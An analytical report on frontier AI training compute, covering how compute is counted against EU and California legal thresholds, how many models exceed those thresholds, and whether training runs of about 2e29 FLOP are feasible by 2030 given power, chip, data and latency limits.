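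Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that OpenAI's fleet has grown at roughly the same rate as frontier training compute, about 4x a year. But OpenAI's largest runs may have grown more slowly than its fleet. The 40,000 to 100,000 H100s that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4.5 were between a fifth and a half of OpenAI's capacity in mid-2024, if the fleet grew steadily that year. The 100,000 Blackwell GPUs announced for GPT-6 Astra equal about 250,000 H100s, or 15% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 and a smaller share of its capacity by the time it trained the model (all calculated here). Fleet growth is therefore a poor measure of growth in the largest run, because a developer can use new chips for experiments and customers instead.

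### Which operations belong to a model

Leaving out experiments makes sense when the aim is to measure how much training a model received, but a regulator also has to worry that developers will arrange their work to keep the official count low. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting everything a developer spends on the work leading to the final system, with a few exemptions. It compares its rules with a 2024 proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by large technology companies, and with draft guidelines that the European Commission released for comment in 2025. The Commission's final text may differ.

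The largest disagreement is about distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". The Commission's draft and Casper and colleagues both count the compute used to train the teacher, while the Forum's proposal lets a developer leave it out. Casper and colleagues call this the "distillation loophole".

A made-up example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose a developer uses 5e25 FLOP to train a teacher model with 300 billion active parameters, then uses it to generate 5 trillion tokens. Generating each token takes only a forward pass, or two FLOP per active parameter. The developer then trains a model with 50 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, including the 5 trillion from the teacher.

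| Operations counted | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the smaller model | 4.5e24 |
| The same, plus writing the synthetic tokens | 7.5e24 |
| The same, plus training the teacher | 5.8e25 |

Only the broadest count exceeds the EU's 1e25 FLOP threshold, and it does so by a wide margin. Epoch AI has raised the same question about synthetic data but hasn't settled it. Casper and colleagues count the work of creating and curating a dataset. They say the Commission's draft also counts data curation, but they don't say the same of the Forum.

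The paper's main real example shows only a small omission in compute. The widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 leaves out DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek used as a teacher. But R1 was itself built on V3, and Epoch AI's figures for the two models are only 6% apart. Including R1 without counting the shared base twice would therefore add about 6% to V3's operations. It would add more than 6% to the cost, since reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently.

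Distilling another company's model is harder to account for. Denain and Wu mention that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude. If we assume 5,000 tokens per exchange and a model with 100 billion active parameters, generating them took about 1.3e22 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the EU threshold. Nearly all the compute behind those answers went into training Claude, and MiniMax couldn't know how much that was. Casper and colleagues, the Forum and the Commission's draft would all let developers make reasonable estimates for services they buy, but developers would still have to decide whether to include the other company's training run.

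Discarded branches are stretches of training that a developer abandons, for instance by going back to an earlier saved copy of the model after a problem. Casper and colleagues count them, and criticise earlier recommendations to exclude them and to count only end-to-end training. The end-to-end recommendation must be the Forum's, since the Commission's draft also covers teacher models. That recommendation would presumably exclude discarded branches too.

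The main reason to count discarded training branches is that developers could otherwise hide useful work by labeling it discarded. But counting them makes the total a worse guide to what the released model can do, because abandoned training doesn't make that model more capable. The same objection applies to recomputation, which Casper and colleagues also count.

Under their rules, fine-tuning by the original developer counts as development unless its only purpose is to reduce risks to society, for example by teaching the model to refuse criminal requests. Both the Forum and Casper and colleagues exempt openly available resources, so a company that fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B would count only its own operations, not Meta's 3.8e25 FLOP. Casper and colleagues don't extend the exemption to resources that the same developer released within, say, the previous six months. Without this exception, a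 company could publish a half-trained model and restart its count at zero.

An open model may already have passed a legal threshold before someone trains it further. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold for further training of such models. For the EU, Epoch AI expected in 2025 that regulators would treat a fine-tuned version as a separate model only if the changes significantly altered its risks.

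### Fixed thresholds in law

These choices have legal consequences because some laws set fixed compute thresholds. The EU AI Act uses 1e25 FLOP, and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, uses 1e26. The second threshold is ten times the first, and OpenAI's total R&D compute spending in 2024 was also about ten times its spending on final runs. No proposal would assign all of a company's research to one model, and Casper and colleagues accept that basic research is a grey area, but a broad definition could still raise a model's count several times over.

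DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training took 9.7e24 FLOP, only 3% below the EU threshold of 1e25. Reinforcement learning on about 760 billion tokens would push the total over the threshold (calculated here). The usual estimate puts the model below the threshold, but it very likely exceeds it if post-training counts.

Casper and colleagues suggest two safeguards against gaming. Developers would file itemized reports explaining each estimate and exemption, and a cost threshold would apply alongside the compute threshold. A developer trying to stay under one limit would often move closer to the other. For example, replacing machine-generated data with data written by people saves the large amount of compute needed to generate it but costs more money.

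### How many models exceed the thresholds

Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 1e25 FLOP by June 2025, but some are doubtful. Eight have no compute figure, and another six have estimates within 20% of the threshold. One of these six is Inflection-2.5, whose developer reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute, or about 8.4e24 FLOP. Epoch AI assumed at least 1e25 because the model outperformed its predecessor, which had used that much. Epoch AI also found 22 models that it believed were under the threshold but couldn't rule out.

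The count treats all versions of a base model as one. A regulator that counted substantially modified versions separately would get a higher number from the same training runs.

There is published evidence that five models used more than 1e26 FLOP, but no developer has confirmed a total. Grok 3 was the first, in February 2025, and Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run. The revised estimate for GPT-4.5 is 3.8e26, although the low end of its hardware-based range is just under 1e26. GPT-6 Astra has no published estimate, but 100,000 Blackwell GPUs would pass 1e26 in about 15 days at 30% utilization in 16-bit (calculated here). The evidence is weakest for Claude Opus 4, because Epoch AI guessed its figure of 1.5e26 from the model's relative size.

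Two 2025 forecasts predicted how quickly these numbers would grow:

| Forecast | Threshold (FLOP) | Date | Central forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 1e25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 1e26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI | 1e26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 | About 10 to 80 |
| Epoch AI | 1e26 | Start of 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |

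The ranges in the first two rows are 90% intervals. Epoch AI's are the results of a conservative and an aggressive scenario.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning assume that the total compute available for AI grows about 4.1x a year, a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4x and 6.3x. They allot 40% of that compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In their basic set-up, the largest run takes between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute.

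The 40% share looks much too high compared with OpenAI's accounts. Final runs took about $480 million of the $6.8 billion that OpenAI spent on compute in 2024, or 7% (calculated here). Too high a share may not distort the forecast much if the starting total was scaled to match known training runs, because then only changes in the share would affect the result. But if final runs are taking a shrinking share of compute, the forecast is too high.

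Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first projects the compute of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and running time, which together give growth of 4.6x a year in the central scenario. It then samples the sizes of a growing number of models from the historical distribution of compute relative to the largest run. The number of notable models rises 18% a year, and the number using at least a tenth of the largest run's compute rises 11%. The conservative scenario assumes that investment stalls once the clusters already under construction are finished, and that only three models a year come near the frontier.

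The forecasts are reasonably consistent. If growth is steady between Epoch AI's two central figures, there would be about 118 models above 1e26 FLOP at the end of 2028 (calculated here). The other forecast is lower, at 81, but its interval includes 118.

The known number of models above 1e26 FLOP is well below what both central forecasts predicted. Epoch AI expected about ten by the start of 2026, but at most four were known then. Even its conservative scenario has about ten by the start of 2027. Much of the shortfall is probably due to developers not disclosing compute, since the forecast covers only models whose compute outsiders can estimate, and those have become rare at the frontier. The smallest of the five fleets in the table above could perform 1e26 FLOP in about five days. Regulators who can demand compute figures may therefore find many more models above the threshold than are publicly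 known.

Kumar and Manning also forecast how many models would meet a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date. Their central forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with no sustained rise. If Grok 4 is the largest run, the threshold would now be 5e25 FLOP, which would include GPT-5 on Epoch AI's estimate but exclude Llama 3.1 405B.

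## Projections to 2030 and the limits they assume

If the largest training run keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, it will pass 2e29 FLOP in 2029. That is 400 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 and about 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4. The figures in the table are calculated from Grok 4, at 5e26 FLOP in July 2025. They show growth at this rate and at 2.5x a year, the rate at which chip makers are increasing the computing capacity they sell each quarter.

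| End of | At 2.5x a year | At 4x a year | At 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.9e27 | 3.9e27 | 5.4e27 |
| 2027 | 4.9e27 | 1.6e28 | 2.7e28 |
| 2028 | 1.2e28 | 6.2e28 | 1.4e29 |
| 2029 | 3.0e28 | 2.5e29 | 6.8e29 |
| 2030 | 7.6e28 | 1.0e30 | 3.4e30 |

The largest run would reach 2e29 FLOP in March 2029 if training compute grows 5x a year, in November 2029 at 4x, and in early 2032 at 2.5x. The starting point matters less than the growth rate. If Grok 4 used a third as much compute as estimated, the dates for 4x and 5x would be eight to ten months later. If the projection started from GPT-6 Astra, at 1e27 FLOP in September 2026, those dates would fall between December 2029 and mid-2030.

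### The 2030 feasibility study

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, a 2024 study by Epoch AI, looked for physical limits that could stop training compute from growing 4x a year. The study assumed that training runs would last two to nine months and that one company could get 10% to 40% of the available power or chips for its largest run. It concluded that a run of about 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, but did not try to settle whether anyone would pay for one.

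The table gives their estimates for each limit. The last column compares them with what has happened since.

| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 1e28 to 3e29 | Largest tracked plan is 2.3 GW, for 2028 |
| Power across the US | 2 to 45 GW for one run | 2e28 to 2e30 | Looser |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents for one developer | 1e29 to 5e30 | Looser |
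| Data | 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 | Tighter for mixture-of-experts models |
| Latency | Not applicable | 3e30 to 1e32 | Probably looser |

### Power

The study's power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, whose 16,000 H100s needed about 27 megawatts, including cooling and supporting equipment. A 2e29 FLOP run would be about 5,000 times as large. The researchers expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, a switch to 8-bit training to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24:

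27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ 24 = 5.6 GW, which the study rounds to 6 GW

US data centres had a peak capacity of about 40 GW. Growth of 15% a year would take that to 90 GW by 2030. Uses other than AI would need about 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI, ten times as much as at the end of 2023. A company with a third of the AI capacity could devote 80% of its share, or about 8 GW, to one training run.

The margin between 8 GW and 6 GW is thin and depends on training runs of about seven months, three times Llama's 72 days. At a single 5 GW campus, a 2e29 FLOP run would take more than 300 days, longer than the nine months the researchers allowed.

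Developers have since built AI data centres faster than this forecast implied. Epoch AI tracks 99 of them, with a combined 15.7 GW of power for computing equipment. That is over half of what the study expected for AI in the US in 2030, though some of the sites are in other countries. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is "low double-digit" gigawatts for the company alone.

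Single sites have grown more slowly. In November 2026, the largest by power was Amazon's New Carlisle site for Anthropic, at 1,037 megawatts. The largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, at 2,263 megawatts in 2028. A run that needs 6 gigawatts would have to span several sites, unless someone builds a much larger one by 2030.

Newer hardware plans support the 6 GW figure. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects that the data centre Meta is building in Louisiana will have 4.14 million H100-equivalents on 1,632 megawatts in early 2028. At that efficiency, we calculate that a 200-day run of 2e29 FLOP at 35% utilization would need 6.6 GW before cooling with 8-bit training, or 13 GW with 16-bit.

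Delays limit the supply of electricity more than cost does. The study estimates that even if developers paid for new gas plants, power would cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030. But transmission lines typically take about ten years to complete, new power plants wait around five years for a grid connection, and transformers can take two years to arrive. The study therefore assumes that supply will grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts forecast.

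### Chips

A 2e29 FLOP training run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents by the study's estimate. If one company could get 20% of the world's supply, that supply would have to be close to 100 million. Forecasts at the time were for 1.5 to 2 million H100 shipments in 2024.

The researchers expected chip production to grow between 30% and 100% a year and each new chip to be faster than the last. The two bottlenecks they identified were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins this memory to the processor. In their central estimate, one developer could have 100 million H100-equivalents for training in 2030, enough for 9e29 FLOP.

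Packaging and memory, the predicted bottlenecks, limited chip output in 2025 more than the processors themselves did, according to a March 2026 finding listed on Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page. Output still grew quickly. Epoch AI reports that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier. If annual additions keep growing 2.5x per year, cumulative sales will pass 100 million in the second half of 2027 (this report's calculation, ignoring retired chips).

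### Data

The data estimate uses the Chinchilla result, which calls for about 20 training tokens per parameter. Substituting that into the usual formula gives

training compute = 6 × (tokens ÷ 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

The study estimates that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens after duplicates are removed, enough for a training run of about 8e28 FLOP. A 2e29 FLOP run would need 816 trillion tokens (calculated here).

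Images and video could fill the gap. The internet has roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, and the study counts each image or second as equivalent to 22 text tokens, which adds about 400 trillion tokens. That conversion is very uncertain, with a range of 2 to 290 tokens in the study, which helps explain why the data limit spans more than three orders of magnitude.

Mixture-of-experts models may need more data. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, suggests that a model that uses about one in 32 of its parameters per token might do best with 240 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, a 4e27 FLOP run would use 400 trillion tokens. A 2e29 FLOP run would use 2.8 quadrillion (calculated here). The post cites evidence that developers can repeat data about five times with little loss, but the larger run would still need about 570 trillion distinct tokens, slightly more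 than the whole indexed web contains before quality filtering.

Developers could also generate data with AI models. The study left this out of its estimates because the evidence was mixed, but it includes a rough figure for the compute required. To train a model with ten times the compute of its predecessor, the developer would have the older model reason step by step as it writes the training data. Generating the data would take about as much compute as training the new model. A developer with 2e29 FLOP in total could therefore do a 1e29 FLOP training run and generate the data for it.

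Synthetic data works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. Nobody has shown that it can replace most natural text in a frontier pre-training run. Data is therefore the least certain of the four limits. A shortage would more likely raise the cost of useful training than stop growth.

### Latency

Even with unlimited chips, training takes a minimum amount of time. A model's layers run one after another, and each batch of data has to finish before the next can start, because each batch updates the model's weights. Larger batches reduce the number of updates needed, but beyond a certain size they stop helping much.

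The study estimates that each layer requires eight matrix multiplications per batch, four on the forward pass and four on the backward pass. Each multiplication takes at least 13.7 microseconds within a server, including the time to exchange results between chips, so each layer takes at least about 110 microseconds. With batches of 60 million tokens, the largest run possible in nine months would be 6e31 FLOP. In the study's example, communication between servers raises the time per layer to about 400 microseconds and lowers the maximum to 7e30 FLOP.

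Even the low end of the final range, 3e30 FLOP, is 15 times the size of the run the study considered feasible by 2030. Two later changes should raise the limit further. One is Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, since the study suggested linking chips in larger groups as one remedy. The other is the larger batch size assumed in Epoch AI's later work on multi-site training, 1.1 billion tokens, which is 18 times what the study assumed.

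### What the largest sites could supply

Actual data centres provide a more immediate test of the trend. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis is the largest known by computing capacity, at an estimated 1.5 million H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI. In 100 days of 16-bit training at 35% utilization, it could perform

1.5 million × 989 trillion FLOP/s × 35% × 100 days × 86,400 seconds = 4.5e27 FLOP

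The table repeats the calculation for other large sites. The capacities and dates come from Epoch AI's data on record-setting data centres, except those for Colossus 2. The trend column gives the range for growth of 4x to 5x a year, starting from Grok 4.

| Site | H100-equivalents | Date | FLOP in 100 days | Trend at that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 1.0 million | November 2026 | 3.0e27 | 3.2e27 to 4.3e27 |
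| Colossus 2 | 1.5 million | November 2026 | 4.5e27 | 3.2e27 to 4.3e27 |
| Google Goodnight | 2.0 million | October 2027 | 6.0e27 | 1.1e28 to 1.8e28 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.5 million | November 2027 | 1.0e28 | 1.3e28 to 2.2e28 |
| Meta Hyperion | 3.7 million | January 2028 | 1.1e28 | 1.6e28 to 2.7e28 |

Colossus 2 could support a training run near the trend for late 2026, but Hyperion would fall short of the trend for January 2028. Even with the higher estimate of 4.14 million H100-equivalents on Hyperion's own page, its total would reach only 1.2e28 FLOP.

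A longer run at Hyperion wouldn't close the gap by itself, because the trend keeps rising during training. If Meta started a 16-bit run there in January 2028, its total compute would never catch up with growth of 4x a year. An 8-bit run would catch up after about 105 days, but would never match growth of 5x a year (all calculated for this report).

These calculations assume that one developer uses the whole site for a single training run. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, and a site's buildings may not work as one training cluster. But a developer could also combine several sites.

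The computing capacity of the largest single site has grown 3.3x a year since August 2024. When Epoch AI allowed for errors in its capacity figures and dates, the fitted rate ranged from 2.3x to 5.1x. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and expects the largest site's capacity to return to trend when Cedar Rapids and Hyperion open.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, written before Colossus 2 reached its present size, estimated that a training run two years later that kept to the trend could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Cedar Rapids and Hyperion would both have more than that. But by this report's calculation, 2.5 million H100-equivalents would take 175 to 290 days to reach the trend for November 2027 using 16-bit numbers, or half as long using 8-bit. Sites of this size can keep up with the trend only if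 developers train for longer than 100 days or use lower-precision number formats.

### Training across many sites

A developer that can't find enough power in one place could split a training run across data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works through an example with 10 GW spread over 23 sites in the eastern US. Each site is near a gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of optical fibre connects them.

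The sites would hold about 3.7 million of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs, with a combined peak speed of 2e22 FLOP/s:

2e22 FLOP/s × 30% × 100 days × 86,400 seconds = 5.2e28 FLOP

The article rounds this to 5e28 FLOP, or 100 times the training compute of Grok 4. The peak speed matches the chips' 8-bit rating, so a 16-bit run would take twice as long. If training compute grows 4x to 5x a year from Grok 4, the largest run would reach 5e28 FLOP between May and November 2028.

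Each site would hold a copy of the model and process part of every batch. The sites would combine their results before updating the weights. With 2,000 trillion training tokens and 1.1 billion tokens per batch, the run would need about 1.8 million updates, or one every 4.8 seconds. Each exchange of results would have to finish in about a quarter of a second to add no more than 5% to the training time.

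A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 km of fibre. Sending the updates takes longer because the example model has 72 trillion parameters. To complete the whole exchange in about 220 milliseconds, each pair of neighbouring sites would need a connection of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. The network would cost an estimated $410 million, compared with about $150 billion for the server racks.

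Developers have already distributed training on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 km apart, and OpenAI split GPT-4.5 between clusters. But a run over 23 sites would have more points of failure and need permits from many authorities. Epoch AI expects developers to prefer large single campuses as long as they can get the power, and to turn to distributed clusters beyond 10 GW.

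The example shows that distance between sites isn't a serious technical barrier. Reaching 2e29 FLOP on the same hardware would still take 400 days, so a developer would need more power, better chips or a very long run.

### Reasons to expect slower growth

Longer training runs are likely to be the first source of growth to end, because Epoch AI expects run length to reach the nine-month limit around 2027. Without the 1.4x a year they contribute, annual compute growth would fall from 5x to 3.6x, or from 4x to 2.9x. If that happened in May 2027, the largest run would reach 2e29 FLOP between September 2029 and August 2030, six to nine months later than without the slowdown. The reduced growth rates, the dates for reaching 2e29 FLOP and the delay are this report's calculations.

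Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates the time from planning a project to using it:

| Main constraint | Company's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
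| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase all at once, because the returns are uncertain. They are more likely to fund a tenfold increase, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next one. Each round takes longer as lead times lengthen. The best guess in the article is that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035.

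The size of that effect is uncertain. Elsewhere the article estimates eight months for each tenfold increase and calls four months plausible. The argument also applies more to a company's total stock of compute than to its largest run. A developer could keep scaling its runs at 5x a year for another one or two years by giving them a bigger share of its chips.

Construction has so far gone faster than the article expected. The article gave late 2029 or 2030 for Hyperion, but Epoch AI now expects 1.6 GW there by early 2028. Gigawatt-scale sites take about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI's dashboard, not counting planning before construction starts. The article also assumed that OpenAI's compute would keep growing 2.2x a year, but the company's spending has grown 3x a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page.

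Chip supply is a firmer constraint in the long run. The computing capacity that chip makers sell each quarter has grown 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and the slowdown could reflect a lull between chip generations.

Leading developers can increase their compute faster than the world's chip supply grows only until they use most of that supply. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15% to 20% of it at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies with a combined 20% share quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share would reach 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five.

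After that, growth of 4x a year would require the world to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, even after allowing for better chips. Spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI began to speed up the economy dramatically. Companies are also running short of their own cash to pay for it. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected on its *AI data centers* page that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

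Memory could limit the size of models. A model with 30 trillion parameters takes up 30 terabytes at one byte per parameter, and the stored context of users' conversations can need as much again. Chips can serve such a model efficiently only if enough of them share fast connections. The same constraint applies to reinforcement learning.

Some independent analysts argue that Nvidia systems suited to models of this size won't be available in large numbers until late 2028 or 2029, while Google's newer chips can handle them sooner. Such a delay would limit model size more directly than training compute, because a developer could spend the extra compute on more data or more reinforcement learning for a smaller model, or train a large model and distil it. But those alternatives may bring smaller gains, which would weaken the case for paying for the largest possible run.

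### Reasons to expect growth to continue

Developers have much more computing capacity than their largest training runs have used. The capacity of the largest single site rose 15-fold, from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 1.5 million in November 2026. Over a similar period, the compute used in the largest run rose at most about ninefold, and probably less, from Grok 3 to GPT-6 Astra. Colossus 2 could repeat Grok 4's training in 11 days at 35% utilization (all calculated here). A developer could therefore return to the old trend for a while without adding capacity, if it thought a larger run was the best use of its chips.

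Spending on compute also keeps rising. According to Epoch AI, Greg Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also found that Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips doubled in one quarter, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

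Chip supply could support a 2e29 FLOP run even if total chip spending stopped growing after 2026. If the computing power added each year grew 2.5x in 2026, and then only as fast as chips improve, at 1.49x a year, chip makers would have sold about 285 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029. A 200-day run at 35% utilization in 16-bit precision would need 33 million of them, or 12%, which is near the low end of the 2024 study's range for one company's share (all calculations are this report's).

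At Hyperion's projected cost of $61.8 billion for 4.14 million H100-equivalents, a cluster of 33 million would cost about $500 billion, or half that for 8-bit training. Better chips would lower the price by 2029, but probably not below $150 billion. The 2024 study also estimated that the cluster would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

Both sets of arguments are consistent with a 2e29 FLOP run being technically possible around 2030. Growth of 4x a year until then looks less likely than it did in 2024, even though supplies of power and chips have grown faster than the study assumed. The largest sites due by early 2028 are below the trend at 16-bit precision, and the remaining ways to catch up, such as linking sites and giving one run a bigger share of the chips, all require committing far more resources to a single model.

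### What slower growth would do to capability forecasts

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimated how much a slowdown in compute would delay more capable AI. It measured capability by time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

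In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. Because time horizon and R&D compute both grew at steady rates over the period, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

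Growth rates here are measured on a logarithmic scale. If compute growth slowed from 4x to 2.5x a year, for example, the horizon's doubling time would lengthen from seven months to about 10.6 months (calculated here).

The researchers applied the formula to OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, which imply slower growth from about 2028. Models would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they would reach it seven years later than on the simple trend. Harder milestones would be delayed longer because more of the progress towards them would happen after compute growth slows.

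Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which models of different sizes use nearly the same algorithms. Time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, becoming about 2.8 times as long with ten times the compute (calculated from their estimate). The fit was good, but it covers only two families, and the gains seemed to level off slightly for the largest models. Allowing for that levelling off increased the delay to a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

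The forecast covers all R&D compute, not only the final training run, so a pause in the growth of the largest run would have less effect if developers kept expanding their experiments. It assumes that the two grow together, but OpenAI's final run for GPT-5 was smaller than the one for GPT-4.5, in a year when its R&D spending rose.

The results also assume that a lack of compute, not of researchers, limits progress in algorithms. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth would still reduce horizon growth by about 45%. But the assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems take over the research and improve algorithms ever faster without more hardware. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which its author calls a rough research note, argues that a shortage of compute may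 well not prevent this. Whitfill and colleagues accept that their model would stop applying if this happened, so slower growth in compute would no longer imply the delays they forecast.
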